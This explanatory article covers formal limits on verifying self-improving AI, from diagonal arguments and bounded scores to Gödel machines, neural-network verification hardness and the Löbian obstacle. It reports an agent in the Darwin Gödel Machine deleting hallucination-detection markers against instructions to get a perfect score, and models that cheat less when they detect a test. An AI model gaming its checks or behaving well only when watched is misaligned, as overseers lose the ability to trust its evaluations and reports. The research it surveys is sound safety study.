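A gate with memory may approve a candidate at one time and reject it at another. But in any one memory state it works like a gate without memory, so it gives the wrong result for some candidate in that state.

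The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a total computable procedure and a candidate can't contain a copy of the reviewer. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that human review must fail. Human review still isn't guaranteed to be sound or complete, because a person with limited time can't always tell whether a program will halt.

Moser and colleagues also provide Lean 4 versions of both impossibility theorems and of the positive theorem below. Lean 4 is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The check covers the mathematics, but not whether the model resembles a real training pipeline.

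### Time limits restore the guarantee

Developers usually evaluate programs with a time limit. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Unlike J, this *bounded score* is easy to compute by running p for T steps.

Moser and colleagues prove that a sound and weakly complete searcher exists for the bounded score if the number of proposals is also limited. The searcher measures J_T(p), then generates up to B proposals, skipping any that takes too long to produce, and runs each for at most T steps. It returns the first one that beats p, or "none" if no proposal does. The limits may depend on p and on the source of the proposals if the searcher can compute them in advance. The result extends to agents acting in a simulated environment if the possible actions and observations are finite, the number of steps is fixed, and the probabilities and rewards are computable fractions.

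The diagonal argument fails because the contrary candidate has to run the searcher that judges it. The searcher may spend T steps on each proposal, so running the whole search takes more than T steps. A candidate that does this before answering runs out of time and gets a bounded score of 0, whatever it would have output later, so the searcher is right to reject it.

However, this candidate would eventually have found that the searcher rejected it, and would then have output 1. By the original score J, it is an improvement that the searcher missed. So the searcher is right about every candidate only because candidates are now judged by J_T instead of J.

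### How accepted updates can make an agent worse

The gap between the two scores can widen with each update. Moser and colleagues construct a series of agents in which each replacement raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. In the version with three updates, the agents face six tasks. The true score is the number of tasks an agent eventually solves, and the bounded score is the number it solves within T steps.

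The first agent, p₀, solves all six tasks but idles for more than T steps on each, so its bounded score is 0. Each update makes one slow correct answer fast and replaces another with a wrong answer.

| Agent | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

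A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all three updates. The bounded score rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3. None of these agents refers to itself or to the gate, and this can happen without anyone trying to fool the gate.

The example shows that the guarantee allows this kind of drift, but it doesn't show that drift is typical. Moser and colleagues recommend re-evaluating the agent from time to time with a larger time limit. In this example, a limit long enough to include the idling would reveal the loss immediately. How fast an agent can drift if its proposals adapt to the re-evaluation schedule is an open question.

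### Gates that make only one kind of mistake

The impossibility argument rules out a gate that is both sound and complete. Either property is possible alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful sound gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that the change is an improvement.

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) describes in *Gödel Machines*. The program includes axioms about its hardware, its initial code, its environment and the utility it is meant to maximise. Part of the program searches for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now yields more expected utility than keeping the current code. The machine switches only when it finds such a proof. Keeping the current code includes continuing the search, so the proof must also account for better replacements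 the machine might find later.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. Consistent axioms can still prove false statements, so the gate is sound only if whatever they prove about utility is true. (Whether such a machine could prove that a successor using the same axioms is trustworthy is a separate problem, known as the Löbian obstacle.)

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. Moser and colleagues show that, for their score J, any gate that relies on a fixed proof system misses infinitely many improvements. As with proofs of safety, a program can list everything such a gate could accept, but no program can list all the pairs (p, q) in which q improves on p. If q outputs 1, it improves on every p that never outputs 1, including those that run forever, and no program can list all of these. If the gate missed only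 finitely many improvements, adding them to its list would produce a complete list, which is impossible.

This doesn't tell us how many useful improvements lack a proof. For the score J, the difficulty comes only from base agents that run forever. If p outputs 0, every improvement on it has a simple proof, the record of a run that outputs 1. Schmidhuber also points out that the machine doesn't need to calculate exact utilities. For example, it may be easy to prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worth the short time the change takes.

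Proofs about large learned systems are much harder to find, so Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept statistical evidence instead. Their gate compares the candidate with the current agent on fresh test cases and limits the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement to, say, 5%. It can do this over any number of tests by limiting the error probability of the k-th test to 0.05/(k(k+1)). This is 2.5% for the first test, about 0.8% for the second and 0.4% for the third, and the sum never exceeds 5%. The gate isn't guaranteed to accept every improvement, so the theorem about coin flips doesn't rule it out.

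This guarantee applies to a fixed, measurable score and requires that candidates cannot alter the gate or its test data. Small improvements can take a lot of evidence to confirm, but skipping confirmation is risky. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, a policy of adopting any candidate that did better on eight test cases accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of runs.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proves a different kind of limit that doesn't involve self-reference. If a gate classifies changes as safe or unsafe by features in which the two kinds overlap, making it less likely to accept an unsafe change also makes it less likely to accept a safe one. In Scrivens's example, the gate's probabilities of accepting an unsafe change may add up to at most 1 over a million steps. The best classifier would then accept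 only about 87 out of a million safe changes, while a gate that accepts only what it can prove safe would accept about 500,000, depending on how often the proofs succeed. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a proof-based gate accepted 35% of safe changes, and its guarantee relied on an estimate of how sensitive the model was to changes.

Scrivens's main theorem assumes that the evidence available to the classifier does not improve over time. Wu and colleagues' gate can collect more test cases as its error allowance shrinks, so a limit of this kind need not apply to it. For an improvement of a given size, the number of test cases the gate needs grows only with log(1/allowance).

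### Benchmarks in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, drop the requirement of proof because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A new testing tool, for instance, may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Their system is a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code, while the language model it relies on stays fixed. Each new version is tested on a coding benchmark. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

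The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, whether or not it improves on its parent, and any of them can become the parent of a new version. Two agents in the lineage of its best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A variant of the system that always built on its latest agent did worse. So a developer might not want a check that approved exactly the immediate improvements, even if one could exist. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

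A benchmark also determines what counts as progress, since the loop keeps only what scores higher. Gains on one benchmark can still carry over to another. The agent that Zhang and colleagues developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's score. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes the test as a ceiling that the agent cannot climb past, which is too strong if it means that the gains apply only to the test. But once an agent gets full marks, the test can't guide it any further, and there may be a quicker way to get full marks than doing the task.

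Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when they used the system to reduce how often the language model made up tool calls and their results instead of using the tools. The agent's code added markers to records of real tool use, and the detector checked whether those markers appeared in the model's own text, which meant the model was imitating a tool call. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model still had the fault, but the detector no longer caught it. This kind of cheating was more common when the agent could read the detector's code, so hiding a gate can help in practice even though it doesn't restore the guarantee.

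### Models that recognise tests

The contrary candidate computes the gate's verdict on its own code and does the opposite. An AI model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test also bases its behaviour on the evaluation, but it needs neither access to its own code nor the recursion theorem. For example, a program that behaves well only when the word "benchmark" appears in its input would pass many tests.

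There is good evidence that current models notice such cues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it studied, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they remark that they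 are being tested.

Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to trust the audit.

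No theorem makes this problem unsolvable. The contrary candidate defeats its gate even if the gate's designer knows exactly how the candidate works, but a tester who knows which cue a model relies on can remove the cue or change how the model interprets it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that outputs a marker when it thinks it is being tested. Telling the model that the situation was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. Hua and colleagues, also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

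## Do these impossibilities survive on finite computers?

The proofs that no program can certify every AI use programs that may run forever and fill any amount of memory. A common reply is that real computers are finite, so the proofs are irrelevant. A computer with b bits of memory, including its disks, can be in at most 2^b states. If it is deterministic and receives no outside input, each state determines the next. So if it has not halted after 2^b steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever. A checker can therefore run it for 2^b steps to find out whether it ever halts or takes a specified harmful action.

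The reply is correct, and it removes undecidability from questions about any one computer, but it is useless as a practical method. Even 300 bits, fewer than 40 letters of text, allow about 2 × 10^90 states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The checker must also store the machine's state and its own counter, so it needs more memory than the machine it checks. Some gap of this kind between the checker and the machine is unavoidable, because the diagonal argument also works with a time limit.

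### The diagonal argument with a clock

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem*, which implies that computers can solve more problems given sufficiently more time. The proof relies on a contrary program that finishes within a time limit. Suppose a checker C predicts whether a program will output 0 or 1 within T steps, counting no output as 0, and C always answers within t steps. Let D be the following program.

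1. D writes out its own code, as the recursion theorem allows.
2. D runs C on that code.
3. D outputs 1 if C predicts 0, and 0 if C predicts 1.

If the first and third steps together take c steps of computation, D finishes within t + c steps. So if T is at least t + c, D answers in time and C is wrong about it. For a limit of T, a checker that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take more than T − c steps.

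For example, let C answer within 1,000,000 steps and let c be 1,000. Then C can't be right about every program that has 1,001,000 steps to answer. A slower checker can be, by running each program for 1,001,000 steps and reporting the result. If imitating one step costs ten, this takes about 10 million steps. The slower checker has a contrary program too, but that program needs more than 10 million steps, so it misses the deadline and counts as silent. (The time-limited search of Moser and colleagues is safe from its contrary candidate for the same reason.)

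On finite computers, undecidability becomes a limit on resources. No general method can always predict a program faster than the program runs, up to the overhead c. That overhead can be large, because D contains C and has to write out all of its code. The construction also doesn't rule out a checker that only judges programs shorter than itself. Such a checker could in principle be a table of correct answers, although nobody could compile the table for programs of any interesting size.

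*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies the theorem to decisions and concludes that any general method for predicting them must sometimes take longer than making them. Lloyd also writes that nobody can shortcut the decision-making process, but the theorem doesn't prove this. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (Sung, 2026) similarly assumes that a predictor has to simulate an arbitrary program step by step. The diagonal argument doesn't need that assumption, which is false for many particular systems. For example, astronomers predict the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules, as *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) points out.

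So an overseer can still use more computing power than the system it oversees, or look for shortcuts that work for that system. It can also watch the system run and stop it when necessary, which requires no prediction.

### Neural networks are hard to check for another reason

A ReLU network is a neural network in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Verifying one means determining whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this problem is *NP-hard*. A method that always solved it in polynomial time (time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size) could therefore be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

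The proof encodes a logical puzzle as a network and involves no self-reference. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a version for formulas made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. For n variables and m clauses, a network with 4n + 2m + 1 units besides its inputs counts how many clauses an assignment satisfies. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the network has 1,201 such units, and its output can reach 400 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but k units allow up to 2^k combinations.

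Running a network in a loop makes verification harder. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study networks with at most four units per layer that repeatedly take their own output as input. Whether such a network can reach a forbidden region is undecidable if the number of rounds is unlimited. If the limit is written in ordinary digits, thirteen digits already allow a trillion rounds, and the problem is NEXP-complete. The time hierarchy theorem then rules out any polynomial-time method, without relying on an unproved conjecture. If the checker's time may grow with the number of rounds itself, the problem drops back to the level of NP.

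The undecidable case needs numbers of unlimited precision, which no computer has. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows the same pattern in transformer encoders, relatives of today's language models. For the idealised version, no algorithm can always decide whether some input produces a given kind of output. With fixed-width arithmetic the question becomes decidable, but in some settings it is still as hard as any problem in NEXP.

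All these results concern the worst case, so they don't imply that a particular trained network is hard to verify. But hard cases aren't limited to rare settings of the weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that even with random noise added to every weight, no verifier is always exact and fast on average for every starting network, unless all problems in NP have fast randomised solutions.

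### Agarwal's two barriers

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, complete and *tractable*, meaning that it runs in polynomial time. The first of two barriers is the difficulty of verification. Agarwal acknowledges that because deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, the relevant result for them is NP-hardness rather than Rice's theorem.

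The second barrier is limited evidence. A tractable checker can try only a limited number of inputs, and two systems may agree on all of them but differ elsewhere. In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a checker that tries none of these can't tell which system is aligned.

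This holds for a checker that sees only inputs and outputs, but one that can read θ can compare it with 0.05. If P = NP, a checker that read the weights could verify a ReLU network over infinitely many inputs in polynomial time, at least for requirements expressed as linear inequalities. This contradicts Agarwal's claim that the second barrier would remain even if P = NP. Developers have the weights of their own models, so only the first barrier is established for them.

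Agarwal also describes the guarantees that remain if developers give up one of the three properties. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Bound propagation, which pushes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer, is fast and sound but fails to certify some safe systems. Benchmarks and red-teaming are fast but can pass a misaligned system.

In a small experiment, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Bound propagation certified a box covering 49% of this square but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. Bound propagation is a crude method, and this problem is easy to solve exactly. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions, so an exact check needs at most 529 small linear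 calculations. Agarwal nevertheless presents the experiment as confirmation of the impossibility result.

### All finite machines, or one

Undecidability can return even if every object under discussion is finite. A *finite structure* is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a set of computers and the connections between them. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. (First-order logic has "and", "or", "not", "for every object" and "for some object".)

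For each machine M, the proof constructs a sentence that describes a complete record of a run of M, including its time steps, its memory cells and a final halting state. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence if and only if M halts. The sentence's negation is therefore true in all finite structures if and only if M never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every M.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita uses this theorem to argue against Melo and colleagues' proposal to build AI systems that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking one fixed finite structure is decidable, but argues that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might become, and that whether such a guarantee holds is undecidable.

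The theorem is correct, but few developers need what it rules out. There are only finitely many configurations up to any given size, so a checker can in principle go through them all. Self-modification doesn't change this as long as the hardware stays the same. The program is stored in the machine's b bits of memory, and the 2^b possible states of that memory already include every later version of the program. The problem becomes unbounded only if the AI may acquire hardware without limit.

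Even then, Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Rice's, rules out only a general method. For example, programmers can prove that a sorting program works on lists of every length without checking each length separately. The theorem's argument against finite verification therefore holds, but it covers much less than claimed.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking a single fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. This objection is better because it concerns computing resources. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that some cases have no sub-exponential method if P ≠ PSPACE, but P ≠ PSPACE rules out only polynomial-time methods.

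### Can a system contain a model of itself?

Another objection from finiteness is that no system can model itself completely, because the model would have to contain a model of the model, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) uses this regress to argue that no computer can exactly simulate the universe it is in, since the simulated computer would have to run the same simulation.

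If the model only has to be a description, a fixed point removes the regress. A quine contains a recipe for producing its own full text, since it can't quote all of that text. It stores one passage and uses it both as instructions to follow and as text to copy.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, from the late 1940s, works in the same way. The machine consists of a constructor, a copier and a controller, together with a blueprint of these three parts. The copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, so the blueprint never has to describe itself. The constructor builds a new machine from one copy, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* adds that a system can't in general obtain a description of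 itself by inspecting itself, although it can hold one that someone else supplies. For an AI, a file containing its code and weights would be such a description.

A program that has its own description still cannot use it to simulate its entire run step by step and report the result before the run ends. If the run takes T steps, the simulation takes at least T and reporting the result takes at least one more, so T would have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible. A program may still predict its own behavior by a shortcut. For example, a program that answers "no" to every question can store that fact about itself.

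A program can also simulate part of its own run. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the recursion theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, a program that runs for a million steps can simulate its first 100,000. Within that simulation it simulates its first 10,000, and so on. The regress ends at the sixth level, where only one step is left.

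In the same paper, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that an AI can keep improving itself without human help only if it has a complete self-description that it can simulate and modify. They find only "quasi-introspection" in current language models. One study they review found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, while another, of 21 models, found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. They expect an approximate self-model, perhaps a record of the system's abilities and typical failures, to let self-improvement continue for longer, but warn that an AI guided by an incomplete model may damage whatever the model leaves out.

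They also argue that a language model can know its own weights only approximately because weights are numerical. That doesn't follow, since a computer stores weights as finite strings of bits and can copy them exactly. They mention more convincing obstacles elsewhere: the weights are far too large for the context window, and there is no established evidence that deployed models can read or change their own weights.

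### Proofs of consistency up to a limit

Limits on length change what a theory can prove about itself, much as time limits change what a checker can decide. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. But for each number n, PA does prove Con(n), the statement that no PA proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. The obvious proof checks every string of up to n symbols, so its length grows exponentially with n.

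*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) describes how to prove Con(n) in PA with much shorter proofs, whose length is only polynomial in n. A proof of n symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity. PA can define truth for these formulas, though not for all its formulas at once. It can then prove that the axioms among them are true and that each step of a proof preserves truth, and therefore that no such proof ends in 0 = 1.

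The diagonal argument still sets a minimum length. Consider a sentence equivalent to "I have no proof of at most n symbols". If PA is consistent, the sentence is true and all its proofs are longer than n. Since a short argument derives it from Con(n), the proofs of Con(n) can't be very short either. Harvey Friedman used this idea to show that they need at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε above 0. Self-reference makes the proof longer here, but does not make it impossible. (A bounded form of Löb's theorem, which matters for programs that read each other's code, also limits the length of proofs.)

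These proofs can't reassure anyone who doubts PA, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including Con(n). It would be more useful if a weak theory that we trust had short proofs of a stronger theory's bounded consistency. Pudlák conjectures that for every theory there is another whose bounded consistency it cannot prove in polynomial length. A proof of this conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that if the conjectured bounds hold for a theory that someone trusts, any proof in that theory would rule out only contradictions in PA whose derivations are much shorter than the proof itself.

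*Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for PA together with a weakened statement of PA's consistency. It is still unknown whether PA has such proofs even for the theory one step up, PA together with the full statement, and the expected answer is no.

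## Can an agent prove that a successor as strong as itself is trustworthy?

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change is worthwhile. Such an AI will eventually consider a successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, but it can see from the code that the successor will act only on proofs. The natural way to approve the successor is to argue that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, blocks this argument if both agents use the same theory.

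### Provability as a statement about numbers

Formulas and proofs in PA can be coded as numbers, so "PA proves φ" is a statement about numbers, written □φ. The box satisfies three *derivability conditions*. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first stated such conditions in 1939, and Löb simplified them.

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
2. PA proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.

The first condition holds because a proof is a finite text, and PA can verify by calculation that each line follows from earlier ones. The second holds because joining a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ and adding χ as the last line gives a proof of χ. The third requires carrying out the argument for the first inside PA, which takes about a dozen pages of tedious detail according to the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

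The list does not include □φ → φ, the *reflection principle* for φ. If PA proves only truths, the principle is true for every φ. It matters to someone who knows only that a proof of φ exists, or that another agent will act only if it finds one. Someone who has the proof doesn't need the principle, because the proof already ends in φ.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence, "This sentence is not provable", is true but unprovable. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is provably equivalent to □H, and so amounts to "This sentence is provable". Löb showed that, for every sentence φ, if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Since PA proves □H → H, it proves H.

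Löb's proof resembles Curry's paradox, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* illustrates with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, then what it states holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. That conditional is exactly what the sentence states, so the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. PA avoids this paradox because it can't define truth for all its sentences. But it can define provability, and Löb's proof uses the same argument with "provable" in place of "true".

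Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). So ψ amounts to "If this sentence is provable, then φ". PA then proves each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one direction of the equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 1 by the first condition.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 2 by the second condition.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 3 by the second condition again.
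5. □ψ → □□ψ, which is the third condition.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. □ψ → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. ψ, from line 8 and the other direction of the equivalence.
10. □ψ, from line 9 by the first condition.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for any φ. The assumption is first used at line 7, and the proof of φ is complete four lines later. PA therefore proves the reflection principle only for sentences it proves anyway, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out.

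Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and Arbital's *Löb's theorem* gives the same derivation. Let φ be 0 = 1. Since PA refutes 0 = 1, the statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in PA to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", that is, that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this statement, it also proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

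Both results hold for any theory T that includes PA and whose proofs a machine can check, if the box stands for provability in T. If T proves its own reflection principle for even one false sentence, it proves that sentence and is unsound. If T proves the principle for every sentence, it proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. PA stays sound and consistent if we add the principle that everything PA proves is true, but the result is a new theory, and the added principle covers only proofs in PA.

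Banning self-referential sentences from an agent's reasoning wouldn't help. Löb's theorem applies to ordinary sentences φ, and the self-referential sentence ψ appears only in its proof. In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently showed that a sentence that refers to itself only inside a provability box is provably equivalent to one that doesn't refer to itself at all. Gödel's sentence, for example, is equivalent in PA to the statement that PA is consistent.

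### An agent that must approve its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied the theorem to AI that modifies itself. An agent *tiles* if its decision system approves building highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat.

In a simple version, a parent agent considers building a child agent to operate the gates of a dam. The goal G is that the town below stays dry, and both agents know that leaving the gates alone is safe. Both use the same theory T, which includes PA and a description of the dam. Each acts only after finding a proof in T that the action secures G. Let S(b) be the statement "if the child takes action b, then G".

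The parent's action is building the child, so the parent needs a proof that G will hold if it builds the child. It can reason as follows.

1. The child's code lets it act only after it has found a proof. The parent reads the code and proves that, for every b, if the child takes b, then □S(b).
2. For every b, □S(b) → S(b).
3. So for every b, if the child takes b, then S(b), and therefore G.

The problem is step 2, which claims that whatever the child proves about its own actions is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S(b) → S(b) only if T already proves S(b). So the parent can complete the argument only if T already proves, for every action the child might take, that the action would be safe or that the child won't take it. The child's search for a proof before acting then adds nothing to the argument.

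This is the *Löbian obstacle*. If T is sound, the child is safe, and anyone who believes that T is sound can see this. The parent can't rely on T's soundness, even if the child is an exact copy of itself.

*a simple model of the loebstacle* describes an endless sequence of agents that all use PA, each of which chooses between "Continue", "Quit" and "Explode". Each agent goes through pairs of an action and a utility, from highest utility to lowest, and takes the first action that PA proves will yield at least the paired utility. Ideally, every agent continues. But suppose the next agent starts by looking for a proof that exploding yields some high utility. If PA were inconsistent, PA would prove this along with everything else, and the next agent would explode. To rule that out, the current agent would have to use PA to prove that PA is consistent, which it can't do.

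### Trust that runs out

A parent can approve a child that uses a weaker theory. Let PA+1 be PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. A parent that uses PA+n can then approve a child that uses PA+(n−1).

For many goals, knowing that the child's theory is consistent is enough. Suppose the goal is to keep the water from ever rising above a certain mark, and a program can calculate the level at each moment. If the child's theory proved that the water never passes the mark, but it did at some moment, the theory could also prove that by calculating the level at that moment, and would therefore be inconsistent. The parent has an axiom stating that the child's theory is consistent, so it can conclude that the child's proof is correct. For goals of a more complicated form, each theory needs the reflection principle for the theory below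 it, not just a statement that the theory below is consistent.

The chain ends. An agent with PA+3 can build one with PA+2, which can build one with PA+1, which can build one with PA. The last agent can't use this method to approve any successor that uses PA. Even an agent that has the axioms of every PA+n has to pick a particular n for its child, and the child's line ends after n more steps. Logicians can extend the levels beyond the finite ones by numbering them with *ordinals*, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so these chains end too.

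The limit on generations may not matter much in practice, because a designer can start with n = 10^100, which is short to write down and allows more generations than any AI would use. A more serious drawback is that the theories get weaker. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes how a person who is convinced that a theory is sound can add the axiom that it is consistent, see that the result is sound too, and repeat the process to get stronger theories. Under descending trust, each child lacks an axiom that its parent had, and no agent can approve a successor whose mathematics is as strong as its own.

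### What the obstacle assumes

The obstacle depends on four assumptions. The agents act only on proof, and the parent and child use the same theory. The parent trusts the child only if it can prove that the child's proofs are sound in general. The parent also doesn't know in advance which actions the child will take.

*Vingean reflection*, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, means reasoning about a successor without knowing its particular actions. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, treats it as one of four problems in designing highly reliable agents. The idea is that if an agent could predict everything its successor would do, the successor would hardly be more intelligent than the agent.

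But many useful successors are predictable enough. If the dam has only three gate settings, the parent can prove that each is safe and doesn't need to trust the child's reasoning. Software verification extends this to larger systems. A verifier can divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups. It then assumes that a move from one group to another is possible if any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. If no path from the starting group reaches a group containing a bad state, the program is safe. An AI could choose successors that are easy to verify in this way.

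This is harder if the successor will go on to design successors of its own, using methods that nobody has invented yet. The parent can't analyse the code of the millionth generation, so it would have to argue that every generation builds only safe successors. For agents that act on proofs, that argument again relies on the reflection principle.

The parent and child need not share a theory if a separate program approves the changes. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system that lets a program modify the interpreter that runs it, but only if a small, independent checker accepts a proof about the change. In Amin's example, the proof has to show that the change extends the language without altering what existing programs do. One change lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. The system accepts it because (+ 1 2) still evaluates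 to 3, but rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

Each proof in Amin's system is about one particular change, so the interpreter never has to prove that the checker is sound. The rules for accepting changes can themselves change, but only if the gate one level up approves. The checker stays outside this process, and people have to trust it on other grounds. The design therefore avoids the obstacle as long as nobody asks the system to approve a replacement for the checker's logic.

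Agents that don't insist on proof avoid the obstacle more directly. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The derivability conditions show why it might not. Arbital notes that Löb's theorem holds for every predicate that satisfies all three, so replacing "proved" with another word helps only if the new predicate fails at least one of them. Suppose the box means "the agent gives this at least 99% probability". If an agent gives 99% to φ → χ and 99% to φ, consistency only requires it to give χ at least 98%. The second condition therefore fails, and the derivation breaks down at line 3.

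Removing the obstacle doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to trust its successor. Demski and colleagues say that Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents would approve similar successors, and they sketch results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

### Does it matter for real AI systems?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff see the obstacle as a sign that something is missing from theories of rational agency, not as proof that safe self-modifying AI is impossible. A rational agent ought to be able to approve a copy of itself, but the most straightforward formal model of such an agent can't. Finding the missing piece might help us design agents that keep their goals when they modify themselves.

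Critics answer that no real agent works like the model. People make plans that depend on their own future judgement and on other people's without first proving theorems about it. Today's AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and even one that writes formal proofs doesn't need a proof before every action, so it is unclear why an advanced AI would run into a difficulty that people don't have. Critics add that experience with program verification suggests an AI could avoid the difficulty, since verifiers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs without relying on any general statement about their own soundness.

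The usual reply is that ordinary reasoning isn't reliable enough. If an AI makes a billion changes to itself, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, we should expect about a thousand corruptions. Proof seems to be the only known way to make the risk per change small enough.

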